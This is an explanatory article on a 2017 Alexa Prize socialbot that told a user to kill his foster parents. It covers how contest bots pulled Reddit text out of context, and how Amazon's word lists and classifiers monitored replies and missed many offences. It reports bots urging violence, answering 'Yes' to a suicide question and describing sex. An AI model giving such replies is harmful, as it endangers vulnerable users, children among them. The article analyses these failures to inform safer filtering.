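# The Alexa Prize socialbot that said "kill your foster parents"

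## What the bot said, and what is known about it

In 2017 an experimental chatbot on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website, calling the experience "a whole new level of creepy." University students had built the bot for the Alexa Prize, a contest in which Amazon let the public talk to the entries. Jeffrey Dastin (2018) first reported the episode for Reuters on 21 December 2018, in *Kill your foster parents*, along with several other incidents from the same contest.

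Alexa answers spoken requests, mostly through the Echo, Amazon's line of smart speakers. In 2018 it was mainly used for everyday tasks such as playing songs, giving the weather and ordering takeaway food, and Amazon editors wrote many of its answers to popular questions by hand. The research firm eMarketer estimated that about 43 million people in the United States used an Echo, roughly two-thirds of the country's smart-speaker users. The contest bots ran on the same speakers with far fewer constraints.

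### The contest

Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in late September 2016. In its announcement, Amazon (2016) asked university teams to build a "socialbot", a chatbot that could talk with people about popular topics and the news. The best team would win $500,000, and its university would get a further $1 million if the bot could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, called that at least five times more advanced than anything then available. He also said the bots were to pick up knowledge and opinions from the web and express them as a person would.

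No team won the $1 million award in the first two years. The University of Washington won the 2017 competition with conversations that averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize*. The 2018 winner, from the University of California, Davis, averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds (Amazon, 2018).

A customer reached the bots by saying "Alexa, let's chat." *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's own paper on the first contest, describes what happened next. Alexa played a short introduction. At the public launch on 8 May 2017, it welcomed the user to the "Alexa Prize Beta", said they would be talking to "one of the socialbots being created by universities around the world" and explained that the word "stop" would end the chat. The system then picked a bot at random, though for much of the contest it gave bots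 with better ratings a higher chance. The bot opened with "Hi, this is an Alexa Prize socialbot" and did not give its name or university, because Amazon wanted unbiased ratings. Afterwards the user could give it one to five stars and leave a comment, still without knowing who had made it.

After the greeting and until the user said "stop", the students' software chose the replies. Amazon converted the user's speech to text and sent it to the bot, and Amazon's speech software read the bot's text reply aloud. Headlines that attributed "Kill your foster parents" to "Alexa" matched what the customer heard from Amazon's speaker, but they were a little misleading because the students' software had selected the words.

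Amazon revised the introduction during the contest, so the exact wording on the day of the remark is unknown. The launch version made clear that the bots were unfinished university software but included no warning that they might say something offensive. A public invitation from the same period, Amazon's *Join the Alexa Prize Journey and Test the Socialbots*, asked for users' "help and patience".

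Ram and colleagues write that users had spent over 40,000 hours talking to the bots by 7 November 2017. Later figures for the same bots are higher because Amazon kept some of them running after the finals. Amazon's *Alexa, let's chat* (May 2018) gives more than 162,000 hours and nearly 3 million US customers. In the second contest, the three finalists alone held 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018.

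### Who stands behind the Reuters report

Almost everything publicly known about the remark traces back to Dastin's report, which draws on different kinds of testimony. The wording of the remark is the best-supported part. The customer who heard it complained in public, without a reporter's promise of anonymity, and Dastin quotes the complaint. He also had sources who knew that an inquiry had followed.

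The explanation comes only from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They told Dastin that the inquiry found the bot had quoted a post from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums, without its context. They seem to be the "three people familiar with the matter" he cites two sentences earlier. They could plausibly have known this, because Amazon scanned transcripts of the bots' conversations and an investigator could have looked up the reply and searched for its origin. But neither Amazon nor Reuters published the finding, so outsiders cannot check it.

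Other parts of the report have other backers:

- Five unnamed people stand behind the account of a security breach in the summer of 2018.
- Three said that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had on occasion ordered staff to shut down a bot. Only one described his reasons for letting the public test them.
- The leader of the team from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh spoke about that team's own troubles, among them a bot that recited an encyclopedia entry on masturbation.
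- Amazon supplied the figure of 1.7 million conversations, and said that customers rated the bots better in 2018 than in 2017.

Heriot-Watt is the only 2017 team that Dastin names, but he does not attribute the foster-parents remark to it. Nobody has publicly identified the team responsible. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) lists fifteen bots that went live in 2017, from universities as far apart as Princeton, Trento and Seoul.

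The exact date is also missing. Dastin says only "last year", which could mean any day from the public launch on 8 May 2017 to the end of December. A date would help identify the team, because Amazon cut the field to three finalists at the end of August.

It is harder to judge what went wrong because nobody has produced the Reddit post, which could have been a joke, a line of fiction, a quotation or a threat. The customer's preceding words are also unknown. A bot of this kind chose its reply to fit what the user had just said, and the same reply would look different after a sincere question about foster care than after an attempt to provoke the bot. Dastin's phrase "his foster parents" suggests that the customer had foster parents, but Dastin does not give the customer's age or circumstances.

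### What Amazon said, and what others made of it

Amazon declined to discuss the specific blunders Reuters asked about. It stressed its work to protect customers from offensive content and said such instances were "quite rare" given that millions of customers had used the bots. It gave no count, and even a low rate could mean a fair number of incidents at this scale. If one conversation in 100,000 had gone badly wrong, for example, the 1.7 million conversations of late 2018 would have included 17 such conversations.

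An Amazon spokesperson told VICE News that the teams trained their models on changing data, some of it from the internet, and that a bot "may accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate". This could happen to any of the bots, and the statement does not mention foster parents or Reddit. The fault it describes also differs slightly from the one Dastin's sources described, in which the bot read out a single post rather than learning bad habits from a body of text.

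Some retellings say that Amazon admitted this. Silicon UK's *Alexa Urges User To 'Kill Foster Parents' In Unsettling Incident* opens with speakers that discussed offensive topics "or urged users to kill, the company has acknowledged." Amazon had not acknowledged that to Reuters. In Dastin's report, "acknowledged" refers to the security breach, a separate matter. Silicon UK is partly right, because Amazon called "these instances" rare and so conceded that instances of some sort occur, but that does not confirm this case. The same article also states as fact that Amazon traced the line to Reddit, without mentioning that the claim came from anonymous sources.

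The Jordan Times ran a shortened version of Reuters' *Kill your foster parents* (2018) that left out the sentence in which Amazon declined to comment. Its readers would have learned that Amazon "acknowledged the event", meaning the breach, but not that it had declined to discuss the remark.

### The breach of July 2018

Dastin's sources also described a breach unrelated to the remark. In July 2018, they said, Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had attacked one of the student bots. The attack compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of the bot's conversations, with users' names removed. Amazon quickly disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security. The sources did not know who in China was responsible.

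In this case, Amazon did confirm that something had happened, but said it had affected neither its internal systems nor any "customer identifiable data". That statement is compatible with the sources' account, but neither establishes whether the hacker used the key to read the transcripts. Silicon UK therefore went too far when it reported that Chinese hackers "had accessed data" from the bot. It also applied Amazon's phrase "quite rare" to the hack, although Amazon had been talking about offensive content.

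The design of the contest limited what a thief could get. In 2017, teams received the text of what users said and a scrambled code for each user, but never the audio, according to Ram and colleagues. A transcript without the user's name can still contain personal information, since people can mention names, addresses and illnesses while chatting.

Dastin's report also mentions a second privacy story that broke in the same week, which has probably helped people confuse the two. A man in Germany asked Amazon for the data it held on him and received a link to 1,700 audio recordings of a stranger, according to Reuters' *Amazon error allowed Alexa user to eavesdrop on another home* (2018). Amazon confirmed the mistake and blamed "human error". The recordings came from ordinary use of Alexa, and neither a hacker nor a student bot was involved.

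### The dispute over testing on the public

One of Dastin's sources said that Bezos had personally approved using customers as, in Dastin's phrase, "guinea pigs" for the bots. According to this account, Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders because real use would test the technology harder and improve Alexa faster. If that source and the three who spoke of shutdowns are all correct, Bezos accepted the risk in general but lost patience with particular bots.

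Ram and colleagues at Amazon argue that public testing speeds up research by providing large-scale data and feedback from real users, and that the available alternatives were poor. Most conversational text open to researchers came from online forums, social media and film subtitles, and much of it was profane, offensive or hard to follow as dialogue. Conversations with live users were supposed to make up for that. The argument is reasonable, although the foster-parents line itself reportedly came from an online forum. Contestants agreed. In Amazon's *Alexa, tell me more* (2018), Curry, a member of the Heriot-Watt team, said that her team had set out to build what it thought users would enjoy and soon found that customers' conversations were a better guide.

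Average customer ratings rose by nearly 15 percent during the 2017 semifinals, and the 2018 semifinal average was 10 percent higher than that of 2017. The public's help accounts for only part of this improvement. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the faster progress in 2018 to a software toolkit that Amazon built for the teams. The winner's average conversation was slightly shorter in 2018 than in 2017.

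Amazon also tested the bots on its own employees before each public launch, and in 2017 more than a thousand employees volunteered as judges. Ram and colleagues found that the employees ranked the bots almost exactly as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). Employees would therefore have done nearly as well as the public at deciding which bots were best, but they could not easily have supplied tens of thousands of hours of conversation.

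The conversations had value beyond the contest. In a 2018 Wired feature reproduced on cur.at, James Vlahos reported that users had by then logged more than 100,000 hours of chats, all of which belonged to Amazon. Marc Groman, a privacy expert who teaches at Georgetown Law, told Dastin that the potential uses of Amazon's datasets were "off the charts". He asked how the company would ensure responsible use as it shared them, a concern that making the bots polite would not have resolved.

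The remark raises an objection about consent, because the customer who heard it in 2017 had agreed to try a beta but had not agreed to hear something like that. Users chose to say "let's chat," could leave at any moment, and heard in the introduction that the bots were experimental. But the people who built the bots expected more trouble than this suggests. At the launch of the 2018 contest, the previous year's winners warned the new teams that their bots would say something offensive and that Amazon would take them offline, according to a Verge feature that MacSurfer (2018) republished.

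## How Reddit text reached the bots' speech, 2017–2018

The students who gave that warning knew how their bots assembled replies. Much of the material was text that strangers had written for other readers, and the software that selected it could check little more than whether it seemed on topic.

### One turn of conversation

Hao Fang led the University of Washington team that built Sounding Board, the 2017 winner. Fang's *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2019) describes the design that most of the contest bots shared. Amazon's speech recogniser gave the bot several written guesses at what the user had said. Each word had a confidence score, but in 2017 the guesses had no punctuation or sentence breaks. Alquist, the bot from Czech Technical University in Prague, got up to five guesses and discarded any with an average score below 0.7 (Pichl, Matulík and colleagues, 2018,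 *Alquist*). If none was left, it asked the user to repeat the remark.

Language software then labelled the names and noun phrases in the text (such as "my brother" or "pizza") and estimated its topic, whether it was a question or a command, and whether the user was pleased or bored.

After that, most bots were made up of several smaller bots. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Heriot-Watt's bot, Alana, as a group of seven. One summarised the news, one gave the weather, one ran a quiz and one gave handwritten opinions about music. Each could propose a reply or skip the turn. The main program removed replies that contained profanity and chose among the rest.

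In 2017 the system made that choice by first going through its priority bots in a fixed order, starting with the quiz. If none of them had an answer, a ranker scored the other candidates. The team's first ranker was a handwritten formula that gave a weight of 3 to a name shared with the user's remark, 0.25 to a shared noun phrase and less than 0.1 to the reply's emotional tone. It deducted points for repetition and for dull answers such as "I don't know". The formula did not measure whether a reply might hurt someone, which the profanity check was supposed to have dealt with already.

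The students later trained a second ranker on 60,000 examples from live conversations. They counted every reply in a chat rated four or five stars as good and every reply in a chat rated one or two as bad. This labeling was crude, because one appalling line in an otherwise pleasant chat would count as a good example. The average rating was almost the same with the trained ranker (3.28) as with the formula (3.26).

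The selected reply went back to Amazon, and Alexa read it aloud in the same voice that gave the weather, though teams could adjust pauses and pronunciation. By 2018 Heriot-Watt allowed each component of its bot at most five seconds to respond, so nobody could have reviewed a reply before the user heard it.

### Retrieval and generation

Text from Reddit could enter this process in two ways. One was retrieval, in which the bot answers with a stored piece of text. *Alana v2* (Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Heriot-Watt's second entry, describes this most clearly. The students built a searchable index of posts copied from popular subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including Shower Thoughts, which collects idle observations, and Today I Learned, which collects surprising facts. When a user spoke, the bot searched for a post containing the noun phrases in the remark.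 It could answer "I like sharks" with "martin luther king jr. only gets a day, but sharks get a week."

That is a decent joke, but it fits the conversation only because both sentences contain the word "sharks". The method doesn't take the meaning of either sentence into account. A mismatch that did not involve Reddit shows how loosely a bot's reply could be related to what the person said. In the 2017 finals, a radio host discussing North Korea with Heriot-Watt's bot said there could be a chance for war, and the bot responded with facts about WOR, a New York radio station.

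In generation, the bot composes a new reply. The usual tool in 2017 was a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, a neural network trained on pairs of messages and responses. During training, the network predicts the recorded response to each message word by word, and the training program adjusts the network to make the recorded words more likely. Afterwards, it can produce a response to a new message. Comparing the two methods, Papaioannou and colleagues wrote that retrieved replies are always well formed, because a person wrote them, while generated replies can fit the conversation better but need far more data.

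Dastin's sources were describing retrieval when they explained the foster-parents remark, while Amazon's statement in VICE News' *Amazon's Alexa told someone to kill your foster parents* fits generation better. Both accounts can be true of the contest as a whole. They could even both be true of one reply, since a generative model sometimes reproduces a short sentence from its training data word for word.

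A retrieval bot is easier to repair than a generative one. If it reads out a terrible post, the team can search for the sentence and delete the post, or drop the whole subreddit. A generative model's bad reply may draw on thousands of examples and match none of them, so the team has no single post to delete. It has to retrain the model on cleaner data, block bad replies as they come out, or switch the model off. Ram and colleagues wanted teams to clean their data and to screen candidate replies before Alexa spoke them.

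Cleaning the data does not fully solve the problem for retrieval either, because a post that is acceptable in its original thread may not be when a bot repeats it in another conversation. Ram and colleagues warned that forum exchanges were often unsuitable for a bot, particularly when "taken out of context".

### How a joke becomes an instruction

Suppose a forum for amateur writers has a thread called "Worst advice from a fairy-tale witch", and a user named SoggyBroomstick posts "Push your brother down the well." Other members reply with worse advice. Everyone who opens the page understands from the context that the posts are part of a game.

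A student's program now copies the thread into an index, keeping the sentence "Push your brother down the well" but discarding the title, the username and the other replies. Months later, a nine-year-old tells an Echo, "My brother broke my bike." The bot extracts "brother", finds the stored sentence and gives it a good score because it is on topic. None of its words would appear on an ordinary profanity list, so Alexa says it to the child.

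The wording is the same, but "your brother" now means the actual brother of the child in the kitchen, instead of the brother of the witch's imagined listener in the thread. The joke has also become an order, because only the thread's title marked it as a joke, and it comes from a device that the family relies on for timers and the weather forecast.

A bot could restore some of this by saying where a line came from. One of the 2017 finalists did so when it introduced "Toothpaste is just mouth soap" as a recent post on Reddit. Sounding Board's introductions were vaguer. Fang gives "My friend in the cloud told me that" as the opening for a fun fact, which is charming but doesn't identify the source.

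### What happened when teams trained on forum replies

The Czech students trained a network on 3 million message-and-response pairs from Reddit. Petr Marek, a member of the team, called the results "really terrible". The bot jumped between topics, referred to things the user had never said, and stated opinions and disowned them moments later. On the team's blog, he described talking to it as "just ridiculous". He complained mostly about incoherence, which was another reason, besides offensiveness, to distrust this kind of training.

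In early 2017 the team replaced text generation as its main method with handwritten dialogues on ten subjects, including books, sports and films. Pichl and colleagues kept a generative network for small talk and for moments when the user's answer matched nothing in the script. They also still collected headlines from Today I Learned and presented them as fun facts.

Heriot-Watt had more trouble with its generative model, which was trained on film subtitles, Twitter and Reddit. The model tended to give dull answers such as "OK" and "Sure", and to copy the nastier parts of its training data. When a user asked, "Should I kill myself?", the bot answered, "Yes." Users were anonymous, so nobody knows whether the question was sincere or an attempt to provoke the bot. Amazon, which was monitoring the replies, told the team to bring the bot under control.

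That answer probably came from the Twitter data, though people often cite it as a Reddit failure. Verena Rieser, a member of the team, attributes it to Twitter in her slides, and the order of events in Papaioannou and colleagues' paper fits her account. The students got their first promising results from Twitter, found the replies "often offensive" and political, and only then moved to Reddit. For that second attempt they used just over 21,000 exchanges, which they had cleaned of profanity and limited to small talk.

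The same paper says that the final version of the generative bot never went live because the team ran out of time. That seems to conflict with reports that users heard its replies. Most likely, an earlier version did talk to the public. Still, Dastin reports that Heriot-Watt's bot developed a nasty personality when the team trained it on Reddit comments. *Alana*, the team's main contest paper (Papaioannou, Curry and colleagues, 2017), names both sites as sources of "inappropriate and boring utterances".

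The students found that word lists missed too much offensive language in film subtitles, because whether a phrase offends often depends on the context. They tried keeping only films rated suitable for all ages. They also removed every reply that contained a name, since a character's name makes no sense outside the film. These filters left so little text that training a generative model on it was hardly practical.

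### Chosen subreddits and clean sources

Sounding Board looked for individual Reddit posts worth repeating rather than trying to imitate Reddit users. Fang lists Today I Learned as its source of facts, Shower Thoughts for amusing thoughts and Life Pro Tips for advice, plus seven subreddits for news headlines. The first three required informative titles, so a title usually made sense without the rest of the thread. To avoid boring or divisive posts, the team also set a minimum score, based on readers' votes, for posts from each subreddit.

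GeekWire reported that the collection held 80,000 entries covering 300,000 topics, was updated daily, and took a lot of time to clear of inappropriate material. The students favoured cheerful posts after they noticed the bot reading out headlines such as "Rocket Attack Kills 17". Their filter also rejected posts containing unpleasant words such as "kill" and "suicide", and the phrase "your mother", which is innocent in itself but common in insults. The same rule, applied to all of a bot's replies, would have blocked "Kill your foster parents", so the bot that said it presumably had no such rule at the time.

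Even so, Sounding Board told people that Santa Claus was "the most elaborate lie ever told". Elizabeth Clark, one of the students, recalled that many users, many of them children, wanted to talk about Santa around the holidays. The line came from the team's stock of Reddit jokes. It contains no rude words, and adults on Reddit, a different audience from families at Christmas, would have had no reason to vote it down.

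Heriot-Watt moved further away from social media, concentrated on news and facts, and added guardrails to steer its bot away from risky subjects. The bot still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation that the team's leader told Dastin about. The entry was presumably fine as an encyclopedia article, but strange to hear from a speaker at home.

According to Cercas Curry and colleagues, the 2018 bot's Wikipedia component searched an index of article titles and opening sentences, first for names in the user's remark, then for noun phrases and finally for shorter runs of words. Wikipedia covers so many subjects that almost any word a user says can bring up an article. A source like Wikipedia avoids a forum's insults and trolling, but the team still has to decide which subjects the bot should discuss, and with whom.

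### Replies written to order

Handwritten rules gave teams the most control. Heriot-Watt's students wrote their bot's opinions themselves, and by 2018 its handwritten component also handled sensitive subjects such as suicide. Users seem to have liked the scripted parts. When the team switched off its two rule-based chat components for about a week, the average rating fell from a baseline of 3.56 to 3.41.

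But scripts are slow to write, and Pichl and colleagues found the longer ones difficult to maintain and test. Scripts also depend on users following along. In the 2017 finals, when a broadcaster sarcastically told the Czech bot that he did not watch films because he was blind, it asked him how he chose a film to watch.

Some teams paid people to write the lines. Fantom, the 2018 entry from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw the conversation so far and wrote the bot's next reply. The team stored these replies in a branching map of conversations, described by Khatri and colleagues, that linked each remark to suitable answers. If another user later said much the same thing, the bot could reuse the answer. Gabriel Skantze of the Fantom team explained why they avoided taking text from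 Reddit: "If you are scraping from Reddit, you have no control over the content."

The Fantom method deals with lost context because each reply is written for the conversation in which it will appear. But it costs money, and there is always a delay. Fang describes the team periodically adding to the map from new conversations, so when someone was the first to raise a subject, nobody had written a reply for it yet. The delay is tolerable for "What's your favourite football team?", which thousands of people will ask, but much less so for questions about that morning's news.

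The team behind Eve, the bot from Brigham Young University in Utah, tried Reddit data but found the result too "confrontational". It then held a competition for the university's students, who submitted transcripts of real conversations with personal information left out. The team scored the transcripts on length and originality, and prizes included an iPad and a MacBook Pro. Unlike Fantom, Eve was not meant to repeat the lines. The team planned to train a generative model on them, so it still could not be sure what Eve would say.

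Nancy Fulda, a member of the team, thought it helped that students at a Mormon university "share a worldview", because this gave the bot a more consistent personality. It was also a limitation, since the bot had to talk to anyone in the United States with an Echo. A campus competition also could not supply nearly as much text as Reddit, or as wide a range of it.

### Why teams kept using Reddit

Khatri and colleagues acknowledged that most teams in 2018 still retrieved text from sites such as Reddit and Twitter or trained models on it, although the sites were known to contain a lot of offensive material. The teams needed text about current subjects for the contest and had few other places to get it.

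Fang explains that public databases could supply a celebrity's birthday but held no amusing thoughts and few facts that anyone would enjoy hearing. Writers could not script enough lines to keep up with current events, and archives of old conversations contained no recent news. Reddit had new posts every day, in informal language and often short enough to read aloud, and its users had already voted on which ones were entertaining. Sounding Board started using the Today I Learned subreddit early in the first contest, and other teams followed.

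Heriot-Watt also went back to Reddit, a year after retreating to news and facts, by adding the retrieval bot with the shark joke. This time the bot repeated posts from popular subreddits, and the team did not train a model to talk like Reddit users. Cercas Curry and colleagues compared conversations from a single day. The 200 that included a Reddit line had an average rating of 3.52, and the 147 without one averaged 3.21. That gap is big for a contest where ratings helped decide who reached the final, but it probably overstates Reddit's effect because the team did not assign users to the two groups at random. The Reddit bot needed a noun phrase to search for, and people who tell a speaker that they like sharks may be easier to please than people who say "I don't know".

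## How Amazon monitored and filtered the bots, 2017–2018

While the teams kept borrowing from Reddit, Amazon tried to keep the worst of it away from customers. In 2017, before the public launch, it gave each team a report card that covered, among other things, how the bot handled profanity and controversial remarks. Once live, the bots had to steer away from inappropriate topics. If a user brought up sex, for example, the bot would suggest other subjects. Amazon also gave the teams its own list of offensive words.

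A monitoring system then checked what the bots said. When it found a profane or offensive reply, Amazon took the bot offline and alerted the students. Ram and colleagues write that the bot had to stay offline for at least six hours to allow time for repairs and testing. Amazon used the same system for bots that had stopped responding properly, and the students could switch their bot back on themselves once they had dealt with the problem. The penalties later became stiffer, and under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2022–23, the company could disqualify a bot over offensive replies.

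Redirection worked only when the user raised a bad subject, so it did nothing for someone who said something innocent and got a horrible answer. Monitoring came too late for a user who had already heard the reply. Nobody has said publicly whether the monitoring caught "Kill your foster parents" or whether Amazon learned of the remark from the customer's review.

Ram and colleagues say that the frequency of such incidents "remained low" throughout the 2017 contest, but they give no rate. Amazon could probably have estimated one, because its analysts checked hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen exchanges by hand. The error rate it published combines incorrect, irrelevant and inappropriate replies, so it doesn't measure the share that were offensive. A bot that answered a question about baseball with a fact about basketball would also have counted. During the 2017 semifinals the rate ran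 between 20.8 and 28.6 percent, according to Khatri and colleagues' magazine article on the first contest.

The word "low" also calls for caution because the monitoring system relied at first on a word list, and a system that misses most offensive replies will report few of them.

### What a word list can and cannot catch

A word-list filter, which is about the simplest kind, compares each word of a reply with a list and blocks the reply if any word matches. By 2018 Amazon's list had about 800 entries covering profanity, hate, sexual content and insults, according to Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*. The fairy-tale witch's "Push your brother down the well" would pass this filter because none of its words is offensive on its own.

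"Kill your foster parents" is a less clear case. "Kill" is a plausible entry for such a list, and the University of Washington's team included it in its filter for Reddit posts. Amazon did not publish its own list in its papers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained the word in 2017. Banning the word would have prevented bots from discussing *Kill Bill* or *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and films were among the most popular subjects with users.

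The trade-off is between recall, the share of truly sensitive texts that a filter catches, and precision, the share of the texts it flags that are truly sensitive. (Amazon used "sensitive" for anything likely to offend, from swearing to violence.) Ram and colleagues found that a broad list had poor precision and a carefully chosen one had poor recall. In Amazon's report on the 2018 contest, Khatri and colleagues give "ugly" and "devil" as examples. Adding them to the list caused false alarms, and leaving them out let offensive remarks through.

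Heriot-Watt's students had found word lists inadequate for cleaning film subtitles, and their leader, Ioannis Papaioannou, wrote in FutureScot that they had the same trouble with live replies. He wrote that some users also accused the bot of being anti-Trump when it was only reading out news headlines. A word list probably could not have prevented that complaint without also blocking the headlines.

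In 2017 Amazon tested an alternative, classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise short runs of words that tend to appear in offensive text. For profanity, the best classifier was more than 97 percent accurate while catching 90 percent of cases. For insults, it was 93 percent accurate but caught only 40 percent, presumably because insults can be phrased in any words. Ram and colleagues also named a category for threats and "inducements to violent acts", which would cover the foster-parents remark, but they published no figure for it.

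### Teaching a filter with Reddit's own comments

Amazon built a stronger classifier for the 2018 contest. The classifier had to learn from a great many sentences already marked as sensitive or harmless, and the main obstacle was that no large collection covered everything from racism to sexual content. Khatri and colleagues therefore had software do most of the marking, in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers calculated what share of the words in each of more than 5,000 subreddits were on the list of about 800. The highest share was 9.7 percent. They treated 144 subreddits with a share above 1 percent as sensitive and 2,802 with a share below 0.2 percent as harmless, and left out those in between. They assumed that people who swear constantly in a forum also post nasty comments there that a word list misses because they contain no swear words.

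Sorting by forum is crude because even offensive subreddits contain harmless comments, so the second stage picked out individual comments. The researchers trained a preliminary model on about 160,000 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and other abuse. The model then estimated the probability that each Reddit comment was sensitive.

The researchers took 10 million comments from the worst subreddits: 7 million that scored above 0.8 and another 3 million that contained a listed word. They took another 10 million from the cleanest subreddits, choosing comments that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed words. They trained the final classifier on these 20 million comments. It was a neural network that read each sentence both forwards and backwards before labeling it sensitive or harmless.

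Nobody had read the 20 million comments to check the labels, so the classifier was trained on any mistakes the list and the Wikipedia model had made. The researchers hoped the quantity of data would make up for this. The training comments came from Reddit, which had also supplied many of the bots' worst lines.

### The test on contest conversations

Khatri and colleagues tested the classifier on 5,929 hand-labelled utterances from the contest. They counted 1,517 as sensitive and 4,412 as harmless. None had been used in training, so the classifier could not do well just by memorising them.

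The researchers ran the word list and several other classifiers on the same utterances. The counts below are approximate, calculated from their published percentages.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Sensitive, caught | Sensitive, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 99.4% | 24.6% | 373 | 1,144 | 4 |
| Classifier trained on Twitter posts | 49.2% | 65.3% | 991 | 526 | 1,024 |
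| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% | 622 | 895 | 4 |
| Reddit classifier, first stage only | 85.4% | 85.4% | 1,296 | 221 | 221 |
| Reddit classifier, both stages | 90.1% | 92.0% | 1,396 | 121 | 132 |

The word list was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed three-quarters of the sensitive utterances. The two-stage classifier missed 8 percent, and most of the improvement came from the first stage, the simple sorting of forums. Khatri and colleagues suggest that Reddit worked well as training material because its comments are conversational and cover similar topics to the contest chats. Adding the labelled Twitter and Wikipedia comments to the Reddit collection made almost no difference.

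Other scores from the same test can be misleading. The word list had an accuracy of 80.6 percent, meaning it labelled that share of all utterances correctly. But a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 74 percent, because about three-quarters of the utterances were harmless. Amazon's headline result for the two-stage classifier was an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.5 percent. This appears to be an average that includes the classifier's success at recognising harmless text. For sensitive text alone, the score works out at about 91 percent.

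### Why rare offences produce so many false alarms

About a quarter of the test utterances were sensitive. The bots' real replies were presumably offensive much less often, since Amazon would otherwise have had to close the contest.

Amazon did not publish the share of replies that were sensitive, but suppose it was one in 1,000. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 would be sensitive, and at the recall measured in the test, the two-stage classifier would catch 92 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of harmless utterances, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms among the other 99,900 replies. Only about 3 percent of the replies flagged by the same classifier would be sensitive, compared with 90 percent in the test.

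How much this matters depends on what happens when a reply is flagged. If the bot checks a reply before Alexa speaks, a false alarm does little harm, because most bots had several candidate replies and could use the next one. But the average conversation in 2018 had between 14 and 15 exchanges, so if the errors fell at random, more than a third of conversations would lose at least one good reply.

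If every flag had taken a bot offline for six hours, the students would have lost their bot more than 30 times over harmless remarks for each real offence, so somebody would need to read the flagged replies before shutting a bot down. The word list would work better for automatic shutdowns, with at most 100 or so false alarms in the same 100,000 replies, but it would catch only about 25 of the 100 offences.

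The balance also depends on where a reply comes from. For a source where more replies were sensitive, say one in 20, the same classifier would be right about 62 percent of the time when it flagged a reply. It therefore makes sense to filter forum posts more strictly than news reports, as at least one team did.

### What the test left out

The test probably shows more about how the classifier handled users' remarks than how it handled bots' replies. Khatri and colleagues give examples from it such as "tell me something dirty" and "you're stupid", which sound like things people say to a chatbot. Half of the utterances had four words or fewer. Reddit posts are usually longer, and a bot might quote in earnest a post that was meant as a joke. A classifier could do very well on short user remarks and noticeably worse on Reddit posts.

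Recall also weights all misses equally, so overlooking "you're stupid" counts as much as overlooking an incitement to murder. The utterances had separate labels for violence, insults and so on, but the published recall figures are averages across these categories. So there is no public figure for how well the 2018 classifier caught incitements to violence.

The classifier's most serious limit was that it processed each sentence alone. When Heriot-Watt's bot answered "Yes" to a question about suicide, the word was harmless by itself, and no filter that checks only the reply could flag it, however well trained. Khatri and colleagues list context, sarcasm and cultural differences among the unsolved problems.

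They also tried the classifier on a few hard sentences. It was the only filter to flag "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", the line that an earlier bot had said to children. It also flagged "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel". The classifier had learned which combinations of words tend to appear in sensitive Reddit comments, so it would presumably have blocked the Santa line for adults too.

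Every filter failed on "You've done so well for someone with your education level," which uses only complimentary words but implies an insult to the listener.

### The students' own filters

Amazon included the classifier in its 2018 toolkit, and several teams used it. In a blog post in early 2019, Amazon said it built such tools so that the students could concentrate on dialogue. Other teams relied on a profanity check or built their own tools. Brigham Young University's team sorted its word list into three groups: plainly offensive words, words that often appear near offensive language, and words that might upset a particular user. The bot would discuss the last group only if the user gave permission. This allowed for differences in what offends people, which a single list for everyone cannot do.

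Carnegie Mellon University's team tried to measure controversy instead. According to *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018), the students downloaded four years of Reddit comments, along with Reddit's own controversy score for each. They trained a neural network to predict the score so that their bot could change direction when a conversation became heated. The network was 80 percent accurate on comments the students had set aside for testing, but its performance in use was disappointing.

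The students eventually worked out that this happened because what counts as controversial varies from forum to forum. On a forum for Nintendo fans, for example, praise for the rival PlayStation might start an argument. The network had learned many of these local disputes, which are irrelevant to someone chatting at home. The team then removed many specialised forums and kept the more general ones, but still could not train a model that worked well.

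The opposite error seems just as likely. A gruesome joke may cause no controversy in its own thread, so Reddit's score would not indicate how it might sound to a stranger.

Tartan also filtered replies by source, a blunter but probably more dependable method. Larionov and colleagues filtered replies from social media more strictly than those from established news sources, and they put Twitter posts through an additional profanity check. Scripted replies skipped this filtering because the students had written them for the bot.

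### The "deeper" problem

Filters of this kind can miss vulgar replies. Dastin reported that one bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which is harmless by itself. A person familiar with the incident told him that catching the reply with machine-learning models was "almost impossible".

A word list can't take context into account, and nobody could ban "deeper" from a bot that might need to discuss the ocean. Machine learning seems more promising, because a model that also saw the preceding conversation would have had much more to go on. Amazon's 2018 topic tracker already worked this way for another purpose. It used the five utterances before the current one, and Amazon reported that this context, together with labels for the type of remark, made it 35 percent more accurate. Applying the same idea to offensive content would have required a large set of labelled conversations,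 which are harder to collect than labelled sentences.

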